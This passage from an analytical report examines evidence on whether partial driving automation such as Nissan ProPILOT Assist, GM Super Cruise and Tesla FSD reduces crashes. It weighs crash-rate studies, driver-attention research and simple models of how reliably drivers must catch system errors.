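Cicchino used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would explain. As in HLDI's regressions, the expected number of crashes is proportional to mileage and is multiplied by an effect for each other factor. These factors were state, vehicle model, model year, the driver's age and gender, and the car's equipment. For BMWs, she also adjusted for two advanced headlight features.

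The table gives rate ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, comparing cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant crash avoidance features. Those features were AEB for rear-end crashes, and lane departure warning and prevention for lane departure crashes. The table omits BMW rear-end crashes because the BMWs with partial automation also had better AEB.

| Comparison | Highways | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
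|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On highways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer rear-end crashes and about a quarter fewer lane-departure crashes. Both results are of borderline statistical significance and come from only 73 rear-end and 69 lane-departure crashes in cars with the system. Someone who saw only the highway results could reasonably think that ProPILOT Assist prevents crashes.

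### The check on slow roads

The right-hand column is a check on that conclusion. Drivers seldom use a highway driving system on residential streets, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system caused the lower crash rate, the difference should mostly disappear on slow roads. The difference was larger there, which suggests that something else about these cars or their owners was responsible.

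Cicchino's unadjusted crash rates make it unlikely that adaptive cruise control prevents rear-end crashes in town, even though it works at low speeds. The rates below are per 100 million miles of all driving, because she could not separate mileage by road.

| Rogue's equipment | Rear-end crashes on highways | Rate | Rear-end crashes on slow roads | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AEB | 525 | 15.9 | 597 | 18.1 |
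| AEB | 422 | 11.7 | 432 | 12.0 |
| AEB and adaptive cruise control | 107 | 10.7 | 121 | 12.1 |
| AEB and ProPILOT Assist | 73 | 8.9 | 54 | 6.6 |

On slow roads, adding adaptive cruise control made no difference (12.1 against 12.0), but cars with ProPILOT Assist had about half that rate. ProPILOT mainly adds lane centering to adaptive cruise control, and it is not obvious how lane centering would halve rear-end crashes on local streets.

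Better headlights may explain part of the difference in lane departures. On highways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes in the dark than Rogues with only lane departure warning and prevention, while the unadjusted difference in daylight was about 12%. But the 15% nighttime benefit IIHS found for better headlights is too small to account for the full 43%. The 43% estimate is imprecise because it includes only 21 crashes in cars with ProPILOT. Headlights should matter less for rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has taillights.

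Differences between owners are another possible explanation. People who paid for ProPILOT Assist may drive more cautiously than other Rogue owners of the same age and gender. They may also do more of their driving on highways, which would affect the check.

To see how, suppose that ProPILOT owners drive 40% of their miles on highways and other owners drive 30%. Correcting the rear-end ratios for this gives:

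- highways: 0.74 × 30/40 = 0.56
- slow roads: 0.57 × 70/60 = 0.67, assuming slow roads make up the same share of non-highway miles in both groups.

The crash reduction is now larger on highways, as we would expect if the system worked. These percentages are invented, but it is plausible that people with long highway commutes are more interested in buying a system designed for highways. Cicchino acknowledges that she couldn't rule out such a difference. Her check is therefore a good reason not to credit ProPILOT with the lower crash rate, but it doesn't show that the system has no effect.

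If both groups split their miles between highways and slow roads in the same proportions, the slow-road ratio would measure the hidden differences between cars and owners, and dividing the highway ratio by it would remove them. The result is 0.74 / 0.57 = 1.30 for rear-end crashes (approximate 95% interval 0.83 to 2.0) and 1.09 for lane departures (0.72 to 1.65). Both intervals include a useful benefit and substantial harm.

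### How often drivers have the system on

Limiting the count to highway crashes removes only some of the dilution that affects insurance claims, because drivers also leave these systems off for much of their highway driving. Cicchino cites a road test in which Volvo drivers used partial automation for 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average, depending on the version. Individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2% to 65%.

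A system that is on for 20% of highway miles can prevent at most about 20% of highway crashes. The confidence interval for BMW lane departures runs from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase. If BMW owners used their system about as much as the Volvo drivers did, that interval is too wide to show whether the system prevented all crashes while it was on or none.

The same arithmetic makes the Rogue result more doubtful. At 20% use, even a perfect system couldn't produce the 26% reduction in rear-end crashes. At 40% use, the system would have to prevent 65% of rear-end crashes while it was on, in cars that already had AEB.

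### Cadillacs with Super Cruise

Studies of General Motors' cars can partly avoid this problem, because GM can often tell from transmitted data whether Super Cruise was on. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs that lacked it but had the same main crash avoidance features. This separates the effect of partial automation from the effects of automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. GM paid for the study, and three of its five authors worked there.

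The researchers matched the cars to police reports from 12 states and found 276 relevant crashes on roads where Super Cruise works. Only 18 involved a car equipped with Super Cruise. Eleven of those were rear-end, sideswipe or road-departure crashes that the system might affect, and GM could establish whether it had been on in eight. It had been on at or around the time of one crash, but GM's data didn't show whether it contributed.

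Owners had Super Cruise on for about 18% of their driving on compatible highways. If it had no effect on crash risk, it would be on in an average of 1.4 of the eight crashes, and there would be a better than even chance of it being on in one or none of them.

Leslie and colleagues also used quasi-induced exposure, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the Cadillac from behind as the control. Using control crashes on the same compatible roads, they estimated that cars with Super Cruise had 0.60 times the odds of hitting the vehicle ahead (95% interval 0.11 to 3.21) and 1.85 times the odds of a sideswipe (0.63 to 5.44). When they compared sideswipes on compatible roads with sideswipes on other roads, the ratio fell to 1.07. Cars with Super Cruise therefore seemed to have more sideswipes everywhere, which makes the system a less likely cause. Cicchino's check used the same logic, but here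 it weakens the evidence of harm.

Detecting a realistic effect would require a much larger study. Leslie and colleagues calculated that if Super Cruise prevented 20% of relevant crashes while on, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles, the overall reduction would be 4%. Detecting that reliably would take about 5,000 relevant crashes if half the cars had the system. If drivers used it for 40% of their miles, about 1,250 would be enough. They therefore reported no evidence of a difference, and cautioned that this did not show the system had no effect.

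GM and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) have since collected much more data. Their latest study covers about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states (UMTRI, 2026). AEB reduced rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 57%, and lane keeping reduced road-departure crashes of that severity by 14%. The announcements by UMTRI and GM (2026) give results for crash avoidance features but none for Super Cruise. A data set this large could give a much better estimate of Super Cruise's effect, particularly if GM added records of when drivers had it on.

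### Lane centering in the PARTS data

PARTS has the largest data set, with 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, but it can only partly isolate partial automation. Its researchers separated cars with lane centering from cars that had only lane departure warning and lane keeping. They did not separate lane centering that works together with adaptive cruise control, as in partial automation, from lane centering that works alone. This matters because Collision Repair Mag reports that 54% of model year 2023 cars had lane centering, while 34% had active driving assistance, the industry's term for the two combined.

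*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the first PARTS study, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, found 8% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes in cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping, and 9% fewer in cars that also had lane centering. The later study of injury crashes also found little difference between cars with and without lane centering. The table gives its estimated reductions compared with cars with none of these features.

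| Road-departure crashes counted | Warning and lane keeping | With lane centering too |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3% (3.1–7.4) | 4.4% (1.3–7.4) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 9.2% (5.1–13.2) | 10.6% (4.9–15.9) |
| Fatal or serious injury | Not significant | 12% (0.9–21.2) |

Dividing the share of crashes that remained in the group with lane centering by the share that remained in the group without it gives the extra effect of lane centering. For all road departures, this ratio is 0.956 / 0.947 = 1.01, or 1% more crashes, with an approximate interval from 3% fewer to 5% more. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the effect is about 2% fewer crashes, with an interval from 9% fewer to 6% more. These intervals are much narrower than Cicchino's. Lane centering in these cars made at most a small difference to road departures over all driving, unless unmeasured differences between the groups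 hid a larger effect.

In the bottom row, only the cars with lane centering had a statistically significant reduction in fatal and serious crashes, and the interval for that reduction runs from almost nothing to 21%. But PARTS did not show that these cars did better than cars without lane centering.

One PARTS result resembles Cicchino's slow-road check. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found a smaller reduction in crashes for cars with lane centering on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more than on roads overall. If lane centering prevented many crashes, one would expect a larger reduction on fast roads, where drivers use it most. The carmakers involved found this "not intuitive" and had no explanation. The result may not be robust, because the injury study used the same vehicle data, with somewhat different crash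 selection and adjustments, and found no significant difference by speed limit.

The control crashes are a further weakness. PARTS uses cars hit from behind as a stand-in for mileage, but fast rural roads have relatively more road departures and fewer rear-end crashes. If people who buy cars with lane centering drive more on such roads, the method will underestimate the benefit of lane centering. MITRE (2025), the nonprofit that runs PARTS, has explored using recorded mileage instead.

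### Is partial automation only a convenience feature?

Neither the police-reported crashes nor the insurance claims justify the IIHS president's comparison of partial automation with power windows. Cicchino states the institute's conclusion more carefully, saying that people should treat partial automation as a convenience feature "unless there is strong evidence otherwise." This puts the burden of proof on those who claim a benefit, which is reasonable for buyers and regulators because automatic emergency braking has already met that burden. GM's own researchers also call Super Cruise a "driver convenience system".

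Police records don't show whether partial automation was on, so low use could hide a benefit. This helps explain why the BMW and Cadillac results are inconclusive, but it isn't evidence of a benefit.

Another reply is that the systems studied are out of date. IIHS acknowledged in 2024 that the cars were already five to 11 years old and that newer systems might be safer. The PARTS data slightly support this. Cars with lane centering from 2020 to 2023 had significantly fewer road departures with moderate or worse injuries than cars without lane features, while those from 2015 to 2019 did not. However, the difference between the older and newer cars was not statistically significant.

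Newer systems still need frequent driver intervention. The US motoring organization AAA (2025) drove cars with recent systems in heavy traffic for an average of 342 miles each. A notable problem occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of cases. The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in. These results give no reason to assume that newer designs have solved the problems of the older ones. However, heavy traffic is a hard test, and a system that often needs correcting could still have a low crash rate if drivers correct it reliably.

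Crash research on more recent cars is also inconclusive. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares 4,669 crashes of such vehicles from 2015 to August 2025 with about 325,000 crashes of other motor vehicles. A larger share of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at night (65% against 29%), happened on expressways (32% against 20%) and were associated with distraction (29% against 10%). These shares aren't crash rates, so they can't show whether the automated vehicles crash more or less often. The larger share on expressways could reflect more expressway driving, and journalists may be more likely to report a crash if it involves automation and an inattentive driver.

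The strongest reply is that FSD works on nearly all roads, so it could affect many more crashes than ProPILOT Assist or Super Cruise. Tesla isn't among the carmakers in PARTS, and neither Cicchino nor the Michigan researchers studied its cars, so these studies offer little evidence on whether FSD prevents crashes. The evidence that it does still comes mainly from Tesla's own crash rates by road class.

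The Rogue results are a reason to read those rates with caution. On slow roads, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with the same AEB but no ProPILOT Assist, even after adjustment for the driver's age and gender, and the system is very unlikely to have been the reason. FSD's advantage is about 49% after adjustment for road class but not for drivers. Tesla knows how many miles its cars cover on each class of road, so it can rule out differences in mileage by road class, which might explain the Rogues' advantage. But owners could still differ, and Cicchino's check is hard to apply to FSD because there are few roads where drivers can't use it.

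## How well drivers supervise, in road studies and experiments

Police reports and insurance claims rarely show what drivers were doing while partial automation was on. To find out, researchers film people in ordinary traffic or make the automation fail on a test track. Most of these studies found that some drivers supervise badly, but they give much less evidence about how many crashes this causes.

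### Filming drivers in ordinary traffic

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute filmed two groups of drivers around Washington, D.C., and the groups behaved in opposite ways. In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) analyzed 30 people who drove their own cars for a year and 120 who each drove a loaned car for four weeks. All the cars combined adaptive cruise control with steering support, but in several of the owners' cars the steering support was only lane keeping, which is not strictly partial automation.

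The researchers coded short clips of ordinary driving, 10 seconds long for the owners and 15 seconds for the loaned cars. They matched each owner's clip with automation on to one of the same driver with it off, at a similar speed, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. The clips from the loaned cars were not paired, but all came from driving above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings.

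| | Owners, automation off | Owners, automation on | Loaned cars, automation off | Loaned cars, automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a secondary task | 47% | 58% | 69% | 60% |
| Time with eyes off the road ahead | 13.0% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 4.4% | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Off-road glances longer than 2 seconds | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

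A secondary task can be as mild as talking to a passenger, so the time drivers spend looking at things unrelated to driving is more informative. With automation on, that time more than doubled for the owners and fell by about a quarter for people in loaned cars.

Among the results for owners, the increase in long glances is the most worrying. Earlier research that Dunn and colleagues cite found that drivers were twice as likely to have a crash or near-crash when their eyes were off the road for more than two seconds in total. But the owners' clips contained only a few hundred off-road glances, so the 4.4% represents roughly 20 long ones.

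Massachusetts Institute of Technology research on Tesla drivers agrees with the results for owners. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. As soon as they switched on Autopilot, they looked down and at the central screen more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Their glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of those glances were related to driving. ScienceAlert quotes the researchers as saying that drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road ahead.

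The immediate change also suggests that some drivers may switch on Autopilot because they want to look at something else. If they would have looked away anyway while steering by hand, the automation did not cause the distraction and may even have made it less dangerous. Comparing the same driver with the system on and off can't settle this, because the driver decides when to switch it on. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a follow-up project at Virginia Tech that is designed to examine whether drivers turn the system on when they plan to do something distracting or are getting drowsy. The project draws on more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months.

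### Whether attention falls with experience

Dunn and colleagues suggest that experience explains the difference between their two groups. In their account, new users keep watching because they don't yet trust the system, then start to rely on it too much, and once experienced may become drowsy or inattentive because they have too little to do. This hypothesis fits the data, but the study didn't establish it. The groups also drove different cars, and the researchers chose their clips differently.

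Following the same people over time is a better test. IIHS and MIT lent 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system, for four weeks each. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) estimated that in the second half of the month, drivers were more likely to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. They were also more likely to be doing something that took their eyes and hands off driving, such as using a phone.

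Two groups of ten drivers each became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The remaining nine drivers were distracted from the start for more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Those nine drove after software updates to the lane centering and the attention reminders. The researchers had also recruited them because they did a lot of highway driving, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the drivers.

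The change was steeper in an earlier trial of Pilot Assist. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

These trials make it harder to attribute the Virginia drivers' attentiveness to inexperience alone. Those drivers also had their cars for four weeks, long enough for many of the Volvo drivers to change their behavior. The Virginia analysis pooled data from the whole month, which could have hidden a decline in attention, but any decline was too small to make the drivers less attentive overall than in manual driving.

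Drivers can also learn with experience how to satisfy the monitoring system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot at the time checked that drivers' hands were on the steering wheel by sensing small turning forces, not with a camera. If it sensed none, it displayed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

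| Week | Silent reminders only, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers let the first reminder appear 26% more often but let it escalate 64% less often, having learned how long they could be inattentive before it escalated. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time around the silent reminders that they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent looking off the road and on unrelated activities each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner.

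It is unclear whether this made them less safe. Multiplying the number of warnings by their average length gives about 970 seconds of warnings per 1,000 miles in the first week and 1,040 in the fourth, an increase of only 8%. The researchers examined only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so their data don't show how attentive people were during the rest of each trip. IIHS calls the effect on safety "hard to measure", because shorter lapses are less dangerous but frequent ones leave little useful attention in between.

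The reminders could also distract drivers. During a silent reminder, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mainly because they looked at the central screen, where the reminder appeared.

Four of the 14 drivers had all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Average attention may therefore be a poor guide to risk if a small minority of drivers accounts for most of the dangerous lapses in supervision. None of these samples is large enough to show how common such drivers are.

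### Inattention and near-crashes

A driver who looks away from an empty road usually doesn't crash, so more inattention doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes. The Virginia study is useful because it also recorded near-crashes, in which someone avoided a collision by braking or swerving hard. Dunn and colleagues found 230 crashes and near-crashes across the two groups, of which only nine were crashes.

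The near-crash rates did not follow the attention results. For the owners, who looked away more with automation on, the average rate was 0.23 events per 1,000 minutes with a system on and 0.20 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For people in loaned cars, who were more attentive with automation on, the rate was 0.20 with a system on and 0.10 with it off, a statistically significant difference. In both comparisons, "on" includes adaptive cruise control or lane keeping used on its own, because there were too few events to analyze those cases separately.

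The doubled near-crash rate in loaned cars is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because it is measured per minute. A car covers far more road in a minute on a highway, where people mostly used these systems, than on a city street. The loaned cars drove 217,207 miles in total, and if they averaged more than about 50 mph with a system on, which is plausible, they had fewer near-crashes per mile with it on than with it off. That wouldn't be evidence of a benefit either, since highways have fewer crashes per mile anyway.

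Drivers may also choose easy moments to look away. If they looked away at random and this caused most near-crashes, secondary tasks should be more common in near-crashes than in ordinary driving. They were less common among owners, who were doing something else in 14 of the 45 events with a system on (31%), compared with 46% to 58% of ordinary clips, depending on which systems were on. People in loaned cars were doing something else in 17 of 24 events (71%), slightly above the 60% to 63% in ordinary clips. The owners seem to have stopped secondary tasks when traffic became difficult, or else their near-crashes had other causes. There were too few events in loaned cars to show the opposite.

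Tesla drivers in an interview study that Dunn and colleagues cite gave a similar account. They all did other things while using Autopilot, but said they had learned which situations were safe enough to do so. People don't judge this reliably, because a driver can see that the road ahead is empty but may not know which junction or lighting condition the system will handle badly.

Early results from MIT's video study of Autopilot were more reassuring. In situations the researchers classed as tricky, drivers either acted in advance or responded immediately, and the researchers concluded that drivers remained "functionally vigilant". However, Dunn and colleagues describe these as situations that ended with the driver taking over. This selection favors a good result, because a driver who fails to notice a problem doesn't take over. The results do show that many drivers supervise competently much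 of the time, which fits with crashes being rare.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

Test-track experiments can expose every driver to the same hazard, so researchers also see the drivers who fail to respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three experiments with highly reliable but imperfect automation.

In the main test, 76 people supervised the automation for about 30 minutes while following another car. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane, which the driver had to avoid without any prompt from the system. Twenty-one drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and the car had reminded them to pay attention.

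These drivers saw the hazard. Victor and colleagues conclude that they did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. Only drivers who trusted the system highly crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. A camera that tracks eye direction would have rated all 21 as attentive, so studies that measure only glances could miss an important kind of bad supervision.

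The experiment shows that looking at the road is not enough to ensure that drivers avoid a hazard, even when they know they are being tested. But the 28% is not an estimate of how often supervision fails on real roads, because every driver met a hazard that the automation was certain to ignore, after half an hour in which it had worked well. Some may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe, or that a garbage bag was not worth swerving for, and drivers did react later to the bag than to the car. The figure also doesn't show how many would have hit the same object while driving by hand.

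Prompts seem to make a large difference. In a related track experiment, the automation needed no supervision and prompted drivers to take over shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them did so in time. Partial automation can't rely on such prompts, because the driver is there partly to catch hazards the system has not recognized.

Other experiments found slower reactions. Research that Dunn and colleagues summarize found that drivers using more automation took 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to respond when it failed unexpectedly. At 70 mph, a car travels about 100 to 150 feet in that time. They also cite a simulator study in which monotonous, undemanding driving made people slower to respond to a hazard and more likely to hit it. These delays are long enough to matter in an emergency, but their effect on road safety depends on how often the automation fails and leaves drivers so little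 time to respond.

### Tesla's figures on fatigue and attention

Tesla's submission to European regulators contains much more favorable figures on supervision. It reports 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million highway miles with FSD and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving in North America in 2025. That is 0.44 events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 without it, a rate ratio of 0.33.

FSD could plausibly make driving less tiring, but the figures are weak evidence of a threefold reduction. They cover about one in 765 of the FSD highway miles in the same submission's crash study, and about one in 5,600 of the manual highway miles. Tesla does not explain how it chose these miles. If the manual sample contained more night driving or longer trips, it would show more fatigue for that reason alone. The narrow confidence interval, 0.31 to 0.36, doesn't account for such differences, or for one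 sleepy driver setting off several alerts.

The way the car detects fatigue could also favor FSD. Tesla describes a cabin camera that detects drowsiness and a system that alerts the driver when it identifies "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include weaving within the lane, a tired person using FSD would trigger fewer alerts because the car is steering.

The Virginia study measured drowsiness by how long drivers' eyes were closed, which does not depend on whether the driver or the car is steering. Among people in loaned cars, 5.4% of the one-minute samples with automation on showed drowsiness (17 samples), compared with 3.4% with it off (10 samples). With so few drowsy samples, the difference could be due to chance. The owners showed almost no drowsiness in either condition. These results don't support Tesla's claim, but they don't contradict a benefit from FSD, which is a newer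 and different system.

Tesla's other main figure comes from the 513 million lane changes that FSD started by itself in North America between October 6 and December 5, 2025. The car had warned the driver to pay attention in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, including 0.6% in which it asked the driver to look at the road. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive, and used it to argue that FSD should be allowed to start a lane change even just after a warning.

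Warning counts include only lapses that the monitoring system detects and that last long enough to trigger a warning. With automation on, the Virginia owners looked away from the road 20% of the time, but fewer than one in twenty of their off-road glances lasted more than two seconds. A monitor that waits several seconds before warning, as Ford's did in the San Antonio crash, would miss nearly all of those glances. It would also miss drivers who watch the road but don't expect to have to act.

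The number of warnings depends on the sensor as well as the driver. The Autopilot newcomers received a warning about every three miles, and about half the time they already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. Replacing the steering sensor with a camera could remove most of those warnings even if drivers were no more attentive. Tesla's 2.5% therefore can't be compared with figures for other systems, and Tesla gives no equivalent for manual driving. Still, 2.5% of 513 million lane changes means that about 13 million began within seconds of a warning over two months.

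Tesla compared where drivers look when using FSD and when driving manually, but the drivers were its own test staff in Europe. The study covers 16,013 lane changes with FSD and 12,294 made manually. Tesla counted how often drivers made at least one relevant check in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line.

| Lane change | With FSD | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 92.4% | 90.7% |
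| To the right | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Trained staff whose job is to watch the system probably supervise it better than ordinary owners do, so these results are weak evidence about complacency among customers. The definition of a check is also broad, since it includes a glance at the car's central screen. The screen shows surrounding traffic, but also music and navigation, and Mueller and colleagues could not reliably tell from video why drivers in their study looked at it.

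Tesla says its demonstration drives gave consistent results for people without this training. That is slight support, because people on a demonstration drive have little time to become complacent and presumably know they are being watched. Tesla could get better evidence from its cabin cameras by comparing how long the same owners look away with FSD on and off, on the same class of road, during their first weeks and again after a year.

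## Whether imperfect supervision cancels the gain

Some drivers supervise badly, yet Tesla reports about half as many crashes with airbag deployment per mile with FSD on as with manual driving on the same mix of roads. Both can be true because a lapse in supervision usually leads to a crash only if the machine makes a dangerous error at the same time. But as the machine improves, its driver may become less ready to step in.

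### The ironies of automation

This worry is older than partial automation in cars. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It argues that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including watching for faults and taking over when they occur.

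Bainbridge gives several reasons why people supervise automation badly. Vigilance experiments found that when very little happens, even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour. Manual skills fade without use, yet the operator usually has to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than normal. It also takes time to understand the current situation. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

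Bainbridge (1983) concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most operator training. MITRE (2021) points out that car owners generally have no formal training in supervising automation.

Drivers are better off than plant operators in some ways. They can see most of what they need by looking at the road, and Tesla owners still drive most of their miles by hand, so their skills should fade slowly. But drivers may have only seconds to act, and Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop that fast.

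### How many errors must drivers catch?

Simple arithmetic shows how good supervision has to be. Call an error dangerous if it would cause an airbag crash unless the driver stepped in. The catch rate is the share of these errors that the driver corrects in time. Then:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × (1 − catch rate) + crashes that neither driver nor machine could prevent

Manually driven Teslas had 0.213 airbag crashes per million highway miles in 2025. If we ignore the last term for now, drivers using the system need a catch rate of 1 − 0.213 / (dangerous errors per million miles) to match that.

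| One dangerous error every | Catch rate needed to match manual driving | Catch rate needed to halve the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 miles | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 million miles | 79% | 89% |
| 5 million miles | None | 47% |

In the first row, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with the system on would face about one dangerous error a year. Such drivers could miss only one error in 470 and still do as well as manual drivers.

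Some crashes, such as being hit from behind in a queue, happen whoever is driving. Including this omitted term makes the test somewhat harder, because uncaught system errors must then cause no more crashes per mile than the preventable part of the manual rate. If a third of manual crashes are unpreventable and the system makes one error per million miles, the driver must catch 86% of its errors rather than 79%.

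Nobody knows what share of the system's dangerous errors drivers catch on real roads. In the main test-track experiment described earlier, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. If drivers missed 28% of dangerous errors on real highways, supervised automation would be worse than manual driving if the system made more than one such error every 1.3 million miles. Real drivers probably miss fewer, since the experiment was deliberately hard.

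### When a better machine is less safe

If new software reduces dangerous errors tenfold, crashes will also fall unless the share of errors that drivers miss rises at least tenfold. The table uses invented rates at which drivers catch errors for two groups, one of which relaxes much more as the software improves.

| Dangerous errors per million miles | Catch rate, complacent drivers | Crashes per million miles | Catch rate, steadier drivers | Crashes per million miles |
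|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 99.9% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.50 | 99.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.30 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.01 |

The first improvement makes crashes five times as common among the complacent drivers. Their crash rate rises from half the manual rate to more than double it, although they still catch 95% of errors. Every improvement reduces crashes among the steadier drivers, even though they also become less attentive.

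The harm from imperfect supervision is limited because drivers can't miss more errors than the machine makes. Once the machine makes fewer than 0.213 dangerous errors per million miles, it is at least as safe as manual driving, even if the driver is asleep. The danger is greatest when the machine is good enough for people to relax but not good enough to drive alone.

Koopman and Osyk (2019) make this argument about self-driving prototypes in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They say that supervisors find it harder to ensure safety as the automation matures, and suggest that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable cars on sale to the public. In a summary of the paper, Koopman adds that the supervisor must be alert and able to respond well, and the machine must also fail in ways that a person can supervise.

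The type of error therefore matters as well as the number. A driver has time to react when the car drifts slowly toward a lane line, but much less when it stops at a red light and then drives through it, as FSD seems to have done in some of the incidents NHTSA is investigating. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because they can otherwise compensate for a growing fault until it is beyond control. She also warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system.

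### What Tesla's crash rates suggest

Tesla's figures for 2024 and 2025 are a rough test of whether supervision gets worse faster than the machine improves. FSD's airbag crash rates off the highway fell by about 40%, as described earlier. Tesla says drivers also disengaged FSD less often, and concludes that it became safer "even as drivers rely on it more". If drivers did pay less attention, the share of the machine's errors they caught did not fall fast enough to cancel its improvement.

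Supervision is more likely to fail on highways, because the driving is monotonous and FSD probably makes fewer errors there. FSD's highway crash rate rose by 17%, but the change is not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and the confidence interval runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Tesla argues that the rise isn't specific to FSD because the crash rate for manual driving also rose, by 4.6%. But that figure comes from a regression model, and dividing crashes by miles gives a 0.8% fall. The highway data are too imprecise to show whether supervision got worse.

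Even a precise crash rate would not reveal how often FSD makes dangerous errors or how often drivers catch them. FSD's highway rate in 2025 was 0.118 airbag crashes per million miles. That rate could result from 100 dangerous errors per million miles with drivers catching 99.9% of them, or from one error per million miles with drivers catching 88%. In the first case, FSD would become worse than manual driving if the catch rate fell to 99.7%, while in the second it would still be slightly better at a catch rate of 80%.

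To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many dangerous errors drivers caught. Tesla has some of the relevant data. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Tesla office showed the miles between driver interventions. Two of them also described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks.

Interventions are a poor measure of dangerous errors, because drivers also take over when the car is slow or taking the wrong route. A fall in interventions could mean that the car makes fewer errors or that drivers notice fewer of them. To count dangerous errors, Tesla would need to estimate whether the car would have crashed without each takeover.

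### Harm that shows up in manual driving

Partial automation could also cause crashes after the driver switches it off. Extending Tesla's five-second window to 30 seconds would probably add few crashes to FSD's count, as estimated earlier, but some effects could last longer. A driver who has just taken over may not know what the surrounding traffic is doing, and one who rarely drives by hand may gradually get worse at it.

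Crashes caused in this way count against manual driving, which makes the system look better. Suppose someone drives half their miles with FSD, at 0.25 crashes per million miles, and half by hand, at 0.50. If using FSD worsens their manual driving by 20%, their manual rate rises to 0.60. The ratio of the FSD rate to the manual rate then falls from 0.50 to 0.42, which looks like an improvement even though the driver has more crashes.

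This would have little effect on Tesla's published ratios, because most of the manual miles come from people who aren't using FSD. Tesla's data would therefore hardly show the harm. A comparison of all driving by people with and without the system would include it.

### Driving more because the car helps

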